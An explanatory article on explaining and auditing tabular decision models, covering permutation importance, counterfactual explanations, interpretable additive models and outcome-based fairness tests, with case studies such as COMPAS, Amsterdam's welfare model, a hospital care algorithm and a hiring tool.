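Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy on a whole data set depends on one input. It does not explain the model's prediction for a single applicant. The user calculates the model's error on past cases, shuffles the input's column so that each borrower gets another borrower's value, and calculates the error again. The shuffled values are still real, but they no longer carry information about each borrower's outcome.

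The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 for models made of many decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended it to any model and called the result model reliance:

$$MR = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}}{e_{\text{orig}}} \qquad e_{\text{switch}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \neq i} L\bigl(f, (y_j, a_i, b_j)\bigr)$$

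The file contains $n$ borrowers. For borrower $j$, $y_j$ is the true outcome and $b_j$ is the set of inputs the user leaves alone. The value of the shuffled input, $a_i$, comes from a different borrower, $i$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model $f$ is about that combination. The formula averages this loss over all pairs of different borrowers, so the result does not depend on a single random shuffle. The denominator, $e_{\text{orig}}$, is the average loss on the original file. A ratio of 2 means the error doubles without the input's information, and a ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on it. A ratio below 1 is possible, for example if the model treats an input as a sign of risk when it is a sign of safety.

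Suppose the lender has a file of 400 past borrowers, 100 for each row of the table above. Forty of the borrowers with both factors defaulted, and 10 defaulted in each of the other groups, as the joint model predicts. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where a default counts as 1 and repayment as 0. Shuffling the cards column raises the joint model's average loss from 0.128 to about 0.150, a ratio of 1.18. It raises the additive model's average loss from 0.139 to about 0.150, a ratio of 1.08. Shuffling the utilisation column instead gives the same ratios.

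The figures differ between the models, but neither set shows how the factors work together. In the joint model, either cards or utilisation without the other makes no difference to anyone's risk, but a reader could not tell this from their scores of 1.18 each. The ratio also does not show whether an input raises or lowers the predictions.

A different loss can change the result. Suppose the lender counts a prediction as wrong if the model puts the risk above 50% for someone who repaid or below 50% for someone who defaulted. Neither model gives a risk above 40%, so shuffling cannot change any classification. Both factors would get a ratio of 1, even though the lender refuses Dana because of them.

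Permutation importance requires query access and a file of cases. Unlike LIME and Shapley values, it also requires the true outcome of each case. Shuffling breaks the links between inputs, so it can create the same unrealistic combinations as marginal SHAP. If several inputs measure nearly the same thing, such as past mortgage trouble, the user can shuffle them together. Fisher and colleagues also describe a conditional version, which measures how much the model relies on information found in one input but not in the others.

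A common alternative is to remove the input, train the model again and see how much accuracy it loses. Fisher and colleagues point out that this compares two models and does not measure how much either relies on the input. The distinction matters for proxies such as census blocks. If a lender removes them, retrains the model and finds that accuracy is unchanged, the old model may still have relied on them heavily. The new one may have replaced them with other inputs that carry the same information.

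### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's file that would have reversed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. They designed the method for people affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it or get a better result next time. They argue that explaining the model's internal logic may be of little use for any of these aims.

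Many changes could reverse a decision, so the method looks for the smallest:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that the decision for } x' \text{ differs from the decision for } x$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's file, $x'$ is an altered version of it, $d$ is the distance between them and $x^{*}$ is the closest version with a different result. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk of 20% or more. Under the joint model, Dana would have got the loan with either fewer cards or lower utilisation, so her counterfactual changes only one factor. Under the additive model, either change alone leaves her risk at 25%, so the counterfactual has to change both.

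Dana can use this advice, and it distinguishes two models that had the same Shapley values for her. But the counterfactuals depend on the cut-off. If the lender refused people only at 30% or more, one change would be enough under either model, and the two counterfactuals would be identical. A counterfactual also gives little information about cases far from the applicant's own.

Which change counts as smallest depends on how the program measures distance. Suppose Dana has eight cards and 80% utilisation, and the joint model treats more than five cards as many and more than 50% utilisation as high. She could give up three cards or reduce her utilisation by 30 percentage points. A program that compares the raw numbers recommends giving up cards, because three is less than 30. If the file records utilisation as 0.8 instead of 80, the change is only 0.3, and the same program recommends reducing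 utilisation.

Wachter and colleagues avoid this by dividing each change by how much the input typically varies:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

The sum runs over all inputs $k$, and $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the median value. Dividing by it makes changes in different units comparable. If the MAD is one card for the number of cards and 20 points for utilisation, giving up three cards counts as 3 and reducing utilisation by 30 points counts as 1.5. This distance also tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs, which are easier to read.

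The researchers showed the effect of the distance on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They looked for the smallest change that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. When they measured change by raw squared differences and allowed only valid values for race, the method mostly changed the earlier grades, in one case from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the distance above, it did not change the earlier grades, and it raised the same student's LSAT score from 18.3 to 34.9 instead.

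The experiment also exposed a bias. For both black students in the sample, the closest counterfactual required a higher LSAT score and a change of race to white, so the prediction depended on race. The researchers could see this because race was an input. If the model had used a proxy instead, the counterfactual could have changed only the proxy, and someone would have had to recognise that it stood in for race.

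Wachter and colleagues' method has no model of cause and effect, so it treats each input as if it could change while the others stay the same. This is often unrealistic. For example, if Dana closes three cards without repaying anything, her total credit limit falls and her utilisation rises. The researchers argue that causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public, and that simple counterfactuals are still useful for tasks such as spotting errors in a file. They also recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, since the smallest change may not be the easiest for a particular person.

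A user who can query the model can check any proposed counterfactual and search for one by trial and error. Wachter and colleagues searched with an optimiser normally used to train neural networks, which is faster than trial and error but relies on information from inside the model. The user also needs background data to calculate how much each input varies.

### What each output asserts

All four methods can give correct results for Dana without showing which model the lender uses, so a careful reader must not infer more from the output than it shows.

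| Method | What the output asserts | What it does not assert |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | These weights give the best simple fit to the model's predictions for altered copies of this case | That the fit is good, or that the same weights hold for other cases |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | On average over all orders, adding this input moves the prediction this far from the baseline | That changing this input alone would change the prediction by that amount |
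| Permutation importance | Shuffling this input raises the model's error on this data set by this much | Why the model gave any one person her score, or whether the input raises or lowers scores |
| Counterfactual explanation | This change to the file, with everything else the same, would reverse the decision | That it is the only or easiest change, or that making it would reduce the real risk of default |

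## The case for models that can be read directly

The lender would need none of these methods if it chose a model simple enough to show Dana in full, which is what Rudin recommends. She argues that a post hoc explanation of a black box cannot be completely right, and that the black box is usually unnecessary because a readable model would predict about as well.

"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. An explanation that matched the model's calculation in every case would be the model, and the organisation could use it instead of the original. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and its reader usually does not know where. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. It is wrong for one person in ten, and people who receive it cannot tell whether it is wrong for them.

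Even an explanation that always agrees with the model's predictions may give the wrong reasons for them. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American crime data. Suppose a court uses a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history alone, and a second model imitates it using race. The imitation could reproduce most of the predictions, but a defendant who read it would think the court's model had used her race. Rudin suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

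This argument applies only to explanations that try to imitate the whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true and still much shorter than the model. For example, under the joint model, Dana would have got the loan if her utilisation had been low. But a true statement about one input leaves out the rest, and sometimes people need to know what a model omits. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. If they had the formula, they could see at once that it is missing.

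### Additive models

Among readable models for tables of data, the closest rivals to black boxes are generalised additive models. Logistic regression gives each input a single weight, so a tenth late payment adds as much to the score as the first. An additive model gives each input a curve instead, so the first can add more than the tenth. Many versions also include terms for pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

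Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability, $\beta_0$ is a constant that sets the overall level, and $f_j(x_j)$ is the height of the curve for input $j$ at this person's value. The term $f_{ij}$ depends on two inputs together, and the software draws it as a coloured map. The function $g$ converts the probability $p$ into log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so the terms can add up to any number without pushing the probability below 0 or above 1. Log odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and log odds of −2.2 mean 10%.

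The explainable boosting machine is a modern additive model from Microsoft Research. It builds a curve for each input by adding up many small decision trees that use only that input, so a reader can look at the curve and ignore the trees. It then looks for pairs of inputs that help to predict what the curves missed, and adds terms for the most useful pairs. The prediction is the sum of all the terms. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the explanation of an individual prediction is therefore exact.

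The pair terms would matter to Dana. An additive model with only single-input curves cannot reproduce the joint model, because it has to add the same amount for many cards whether utilisation is high or low. An additive model with a pair term can reproduce it, and the map would show a raised corner for applicants with many cards and high utilisation. Dana's LIME weights and Shapley values did not show her this interaction.

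### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for models that can be read directly comes from a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.) But the researchers also trained a rule-based model, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

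Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A hospital that trusted the prediction might have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

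The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it but did not know what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also got extra care, for instance, a network might have recommended sending them home too. The researchers decided the networks were too risky for patients and used logistic regression, in which they could change the weight for asthma.

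Testing the model's predictions against the hospitals' records would not have revealed the danger. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the model's predictions for them were correct.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model, using records of 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each. The model had 56 terms, one for each input and ten for pairs of inputs, and a reviewer can read them one at a time. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at about 70 and rises to +0.35 at 86. Suppose a patient starts from log odds of −2.2, a risk of 10%, and every term except age is zero. If she is 86, her log odds are −1.85 and her risk is about 14%. A temperature above 41.5°C would add at least 1 to her log odds, raising her risk to about 30% or more.

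Some of the curves looked wrong. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the earlier project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The data contained no patients in that range because the hospitals had recorded normal heart rates as zero.

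The reviewer edits the model by deleting or redrawing a curve. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the predictions up or down overall. Redrawing is harder because a doctor may know that asthma should raise the risk, but cannot tell from the data by how much if nearly all the asthma patients had intensive care. The reviewer may also need to edit more than one curve. A patient with asthma and chronic lung disease would still get a lower score until someone also corrected the lung disease curve.

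The reviewer also has to know what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, called the unedited model correct for insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual care. The asthma curve is a fault only if a hospital uses the model to choose patients' care. The reviewer cannot learn this from the curve alone, or learn that intensive care is the cause of its shape.

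The pneumonia case is strong evidence that people should understand a model before using it on patients. It is weaker evidence that the model has to be readable, since a post hoc method might also have shown that asthma lowered the neural network's predictions. The additive model's advantage was completeness, because a doctor who had read all 56 terms knew that nothing else affected its predictions.

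That advantage shrinks as models grow. The same study included a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, the researchers showed the six terms that added most to the patient's risk, rather than trying to examine the whole model. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that even single terms are often too irregular for a practitioner to compare with what she knows about the subject.

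### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well on FICO's data, and one of them, an additive model, won a prize. The additive model for pneumonia had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the two black boxes it was compared with (0.846 and 0.849).

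She also suggests why this might happen often. When data is limited, many models of different kinds usually predict almost equally well, and she calls this group the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a readable model. This is a reason to look for one, but it does not guarantee that one exists for a particular problem.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) took the opposite view in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They agreed that readable models are as accurate as others in some applications, but called a restriction to such models "often a severe limitation".

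Recent comparisons of explainable boosting machines with boosted trees are mixed. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial. The explainable boosting machine had the highest average AUC, 0.919, but two kinds of boosted trees were close behind at 0.917. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the explainable boosting machine beat one popular kind of boosted trees at predicting quantities, though readable models still trailed the best black boxes.

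The explainable boosting machine did worse in *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark that ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Its best version scored 1292, while LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, scored 1532. Under the usual Elo formula, LightGBM should win on about four datasets in five. Elo does not show how large the wins are, but TabArena also measured each method's gap from the best result on each dataset, which averaged 14.4% for the explainable boosting machine and 8.3% for LightGBM.

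Boosted trees are no longer the strongest black boxes. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks trained on many tables that can make predictions for a new one without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an Elo rating of 1747 for one such model on TabArena's 51 datasets, against 1394 for the best version of CatBoost, a boosted-tree method. *TabAbax* (2026) reports an October 2026 leaderboard covering 41 methods and 142 datasets. Foundation models hold the top ten places, and linear models, the only readable type included, are near the bottom.

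Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, tried to make foundation models easier to inspect. Their version predicts by taking a weighted average of past cases' outcomes, and it performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A lender could see which past borrowers had the most weight in Dana's score. But a neural network still calculates how similar she is to each of them, so the lender would not know why those borrowers had the most weight.

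Rudin's claim about accuracy is therefore harder to defend as a general rule than it was in 2018, though it may still be true for a particular lender. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models lose accuracy when the result depends on many inputs interacting at once, but remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. Simplifying the terms can also reduce accuracy. Koike replaced the irregular terms with 15 smooth ones shaped like hills or valleys, each depending on at most two inputs. On bike-rental data, the typical error was 66, compared with 49 for an explainable boosting machine with pair terms and 100 for one without them.

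A lender can train a readable model and a black box on its own data to find out how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using the readable one. Rudin proposes two rules that would make organisations do this. The stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would only require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models were. A regulator could then see whether the lender was giving up readability for a large gain in accuracy or almost none.

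Choosing a readable model would take some work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, it found no stable ranking and no reliable way to tell in advance which method would do best. A lender would have to try several, and the methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train. Rudin accepts that readable models demand more computation and expertise, but considers that preferable to using a flawed model for a high-stakes decision.

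### The dispute over COMPAS

Outsiders had to guess how the COMPAS model worked. The news organisation ProPublica collected the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and fitted a regression to them. Race helped to predict the score even after ProPublica allowed for age, sex and criminal history, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. The company behind COMPAS rejected the charge, relying on a different definition of fairness.

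Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, thought that ProPublica had misread the model. ProPublica's regression assumed that the score changes by the same amount with each year of age, and the company's documentation describes the formula that way. The researchers checked this by looking at the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal record. If the documentation was right, these scores would lie on a straight line, but they fell by 0.056 a year up to age 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50.

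The researchers then subtracted their estimate of the effect of age and tried to predict the rest of the score with and without race. Race made little difference. With the most accurate method, the typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are known. ProPublica's regression was the kind of imitation Rudin warns about, since it could have used race to reproduce scores that the real formula calculated without it.

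But Rudin and colleagues were also guessing, because they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, some of which may be proxies for race. They acknowledged that they could not verify their hypotheses. Anyone with the formula could have checked whether it used age the way the company said.

Knowing the formula would not have settled whether COMPAS was fair. ProPublica had also used scores and later arrests to calculate the model's error rates, and found that they differed between black and white defendants. Publishing the formula would not change those rates, and a simpler model might have similar ones. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by this measure, partly because the black defendants in the data tended to be younger.

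"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" argues that transparency is itself a kind of fairness, because it lets people challenge their scores. If 1% of the answers on the 137-item COMPAS questionnaire were wrong, about three questionnaires in four would contain at least one mistake. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole after such a mistake. He found the wrong answer on his form, but because the formula was secret, he could not show that it had affected his score.

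### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand an applicant's bank statements and visit her home unannounced, so a mistaken flag can do real harm. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later gained access to several versions of the model and described it in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished by the Pulitzer Center.

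The city did much of what Rudin recommends. It chose an explainable boosting machine with only 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The journalists could make up an applicant and see how the model would score her.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two problems with them. Labeling a case as worth investigating was partly a matter of opinion, and more than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with.

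The city then ran the model on recent applications, and its experts checked the ones the model had flagged. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures of fairness for this first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
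| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. To reduce the gap, it changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave cases worth investigating more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less weight otherwise, and did the reverse for the remaining cases. This almost eliminated the gap. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

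From June to August 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low, which is unsurprising given how many of the training cases were worth investigating. It found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Some of the reversal could be due to chance, since each group had fairly few of the 1,600 applications.

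Being able to read the model did not help the city much with these biases. The 15 curves showed how assets or earlier benefits affected the score, but not how those inputs differed between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, or whether past investigators had judged the two groups alike. The city found both biases by counting mistaken flags in each group, which it could also have done with a black box. Readability did let the city control which inputs the model used, and let outsiders check the city's account of them, which nobody could do with COMPAS.

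Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, saying he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with such bias. Some of the team wanted another year to improve it, but they could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to using caseworkers. The city's own analysis found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

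## The case for testing outcomes first

Supporters of testing first think every organisation should begin by counting decisions and mistakes in each group, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. A model harms people through its decisions, so the organisation should measure those before trying to explain them. It can do this with any kind of model, and afterwards it knows whether there is a gap between groups that needs explaining.

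Testing outcomes is a practice older than machine learning. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa traces it to the 1960s, when social scientists began checking whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines developed for travel agents, was an early piece of software tested this way. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were often missing from the search results, and they showed the bias by collecting data, without seeing the program. When the US Civil Aeronautics Board investigated in 1983, American's president replied, in effect, that the system did favour the airline and had been built to do so. The Board eventually banned the practice.

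*Beyond Explainability* (Burt, Shirrell and colleagues, 2018) applies similar thinking to risk management. The Future of Privacy Forum, a US nonprofit, published the guide with Immuta, which sells data-management software. The guide recommends that organisations govern a technology its creators cannot fully explain by dividing the work among three groups. The first builds and tests the model. The second, made up of other data scientists and lawyers, checks the data, assumptions and methods. The third reviews everything again at least every six months. Between reviews, staff watch for inputs that differ from the training data and for unusual outputs, and they know how to withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

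Hardly any of this requires a person to follow the model's calculation. But Burt and colleagues still thought explainability mattered. They wanted organisations to consider it when deciding how closely to review a model, and to give it up only as a conscious decision.

### Three kinds of test

An organisation can compare decisions or errors across groups, change a group marker in otherwise identical cases, or send the model a small number of carefully chosen queries, and these tests need different data.

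| Test | Access to the model | Protected characteristics | True outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare approval rates | Records of its decisions | Needed for real applicants | Not needed |
| Compare error rates | Records of its decisions | Needed for real applicants | Needed |
| Change a name or group marker | Ability to submit invented cases | The tester assigns them | Not needed |
| Send chosen queries to estimate a gap in approval rates | Query access | Needed for a pool of realistic cases | Not needed |

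**Comparing groups.** The adverse impact ratio measures the size of a gap in approval rates, but the tester also has to check whether the gap could be chance. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) used a standard formula for this:

$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two groups' approval rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ is the approval rate for both groups combined. If the groups had the same chance of approval, $z$ would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. Approval rates of 50% and 40% give a $z$ of 1.42 with 100 applicants in each group and 14.2 with 10,000. This gap becomes significant at about 190 applicants in each group.

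Data on the protected characteristic is often the hardest to get. An organisation that keeps race out of its model may never have recorded it. It can then compare racial groups only by estimating race from other information, and mistakes in the estimates carry over into the measured gap.

In a correspondence study, researchers send employers invented applications with names that suggest different races or sexes, and compare the replies. Bommasani and colleagues describe the largest such study, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. The résumés also differed in other details, which the researchers chose to make them equally appealing to each employer. They found discrimination against distinctively black names at 7% of positions.

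Testing a model this way takes far fewer cases than testing a recruiter. A recruiter might reject one of two equal applicants by chance, so researchers need many applications to see a pattern. Most scoring models always give the same output for the same input, so a single pair is enough to show that the marker made a difference in that case.

This kind of test misses proxies, so Burt and colleagues recommended both altering sensitive inputs and checking the outputs for signs of them.

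Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the gap in approval rates between two groups to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If she picks people at random and sends their files to the model, she may need about 770 from each group. She can use far fewer if she knows something about the model's form. Suppose she has the files of 1,000 people and knows that the model approves everyone above a secret income. She sorts the files by income and queries the one in the middle. If the model approves that person, it will approve everyone with a higher income, so she needs to search only the lower half. She keeps halving the remaining files this way, and after ten queries she knows the model's decision for all 1,000 people and can calculate the gap between the groups in her file exactly.

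In doing so she has also reconstructed the model, which its owner may not want. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose a way to avoid this. They define the gap as the largest difference between any two groups:

$$\mu = \max_{i,j}\;\bigl(E[h(X)\mid X \in \text{group } i] - E[h(X)\mid X \in \text{group } j]\bigr)$$

where $h(X)$ is the model's decision about person $X$. Their auditor chooses queries that compare people from different groups, and learns how the model treats the groups relative to each other without learning the whole model. The researchers show that working back from the comparisons to the model is computationally hard. The auditor also finds out which kinds of people face the largest gaps, which a single ratio would not tell her. She still needs a pool of realistic cases, because a large gap among people who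 hardly ever apply has little effect on the total.

An owner who knows about the audit might also falsify the answers. Ajarra and Basu's version for this situation needs extra queries and works only if the chance of a false answer stays below one half.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The best-known success of outcome testing involves a commercial algorithm that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply similar tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the algorithm's scores, which were calculated without using race, for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the extra care if they scored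 above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers compared patients with equal scores. If the score measured the need for care equally well in both groups, then black and white patients with the same score should be equally ill on average:

$$E[H \mid R, \text{black}] = E[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

where $H$ is a measure of health and $R$ is the score. They were not equally ill. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

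To see how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. The proportion of black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The comparison could have had the same flaw as the pneumonia data, in which intensive care had made asthma look protective. If the extra care had greatly improved recipients' health, their later health would have been a poor measure of how much they had needed it. The researchers ran several checks to rule out a large effect like this.

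The researchers found the cause by looking at the model's target, the quantity it had learned to predict. The hospital wanted to know who would need care, but the developers had trained the model to predict each patient's cost. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, the average cost was $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination. Since less money was spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients, a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate black patients' needs.

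The researchers then trained three models in the same way on different targets, again without race, and looked at the patients each model put in the top 3%.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

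Changing the target nearly doubled the number of black patients in the top group. The model that predicted chronic conditions captured less of the total cost but more of the illness, which presumably matters more for a care programme.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the bias. By its measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

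Feature attribution would probably have missed the cause. SHAP might have shown, correctly, that a patient's earlier costs and diagnoses raised her score, which looks normal in a model that predicts cost. Permutation importance would have measured the model's error against cost, which was the wrong target. Even a readable model could have had a sensible curve for every input.

Someone who wants explanation first can still fairly point out that the algorithm would have passed a different outcome test, one comparing predicted costs with actual costs. Obermeyer and colleagues chose the right comparison because they had asked what the score was for. They also had unusual access to the model's inputs and target and to the patients' later health. They note that outside researchers can document a disparity but struggle to learn why it arises.

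This reply is right that counting alone would not have repaired the algorithm. But the researchers only needed to know that the model predicts next year's medical costs, which a manufacturer could disclose without explaining any of its scores. So the case supports asking what a model predicts before choosing a test. It gives much less support to the idea that someone must first understand how the model calculates its predictions.

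### The hiring tool that passed

Pymetrics, which sold hiring tools, had reason to think its models were fair. It tried to remove bias from each one, and its own researchers had compared recommendation rates across many groups and found no gap that would attract scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues later obtained Pymetrics's data from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that the company could not edit or veto their work. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

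Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of people chosen at random from its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone else. Because the model scored game results, the researchers could not audit it by changing the name on a résumé, so they compared groups.

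Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The lowest rate divided by the highest is 0.90, which is above four-fifths. This agreed with the company's earlier result.

The researchers then tested each position separately, as the US guidelines do for employers. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on black applicants, 10.6% had adverse impact against them, and those positions received 25.9% of all applications from black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-recommended group in those positions, about 40,800 more of their applications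 would have gone forward.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, explains with an example how both results can be true. Suppose a tool often recommends black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
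|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

The combined rates are identical, although a black applicant for the finance job has only 60% of a white applicant's chance. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham (2026) that they had found roughly this pattern. But the real figures look less like two opposite biases cancelling out, because only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants. It seems more likely that many positions with small gaps diluted the large gaps in the others.

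Sorting the positions by type of work did not help much. For computing and mathematical jobs as a whole, the ratio for black applicants was 0.81, just high enough to pass, but one position in six had adverse impact against them.

The same thing can happen within groups of people. A model might treat black applicants and women acceptably on average but reject black women far more often than anyone else. An auditor can look for this by dividing the data further, but each division leaves fewer people to compare. With 30 applicants in each of two groups, a gap must be about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms, so Bommasani and colleagues used a stricter standard. Without it, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against black applicants.

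About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers therefore expect that they undercounted the affected applications and positions, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people gave their race.

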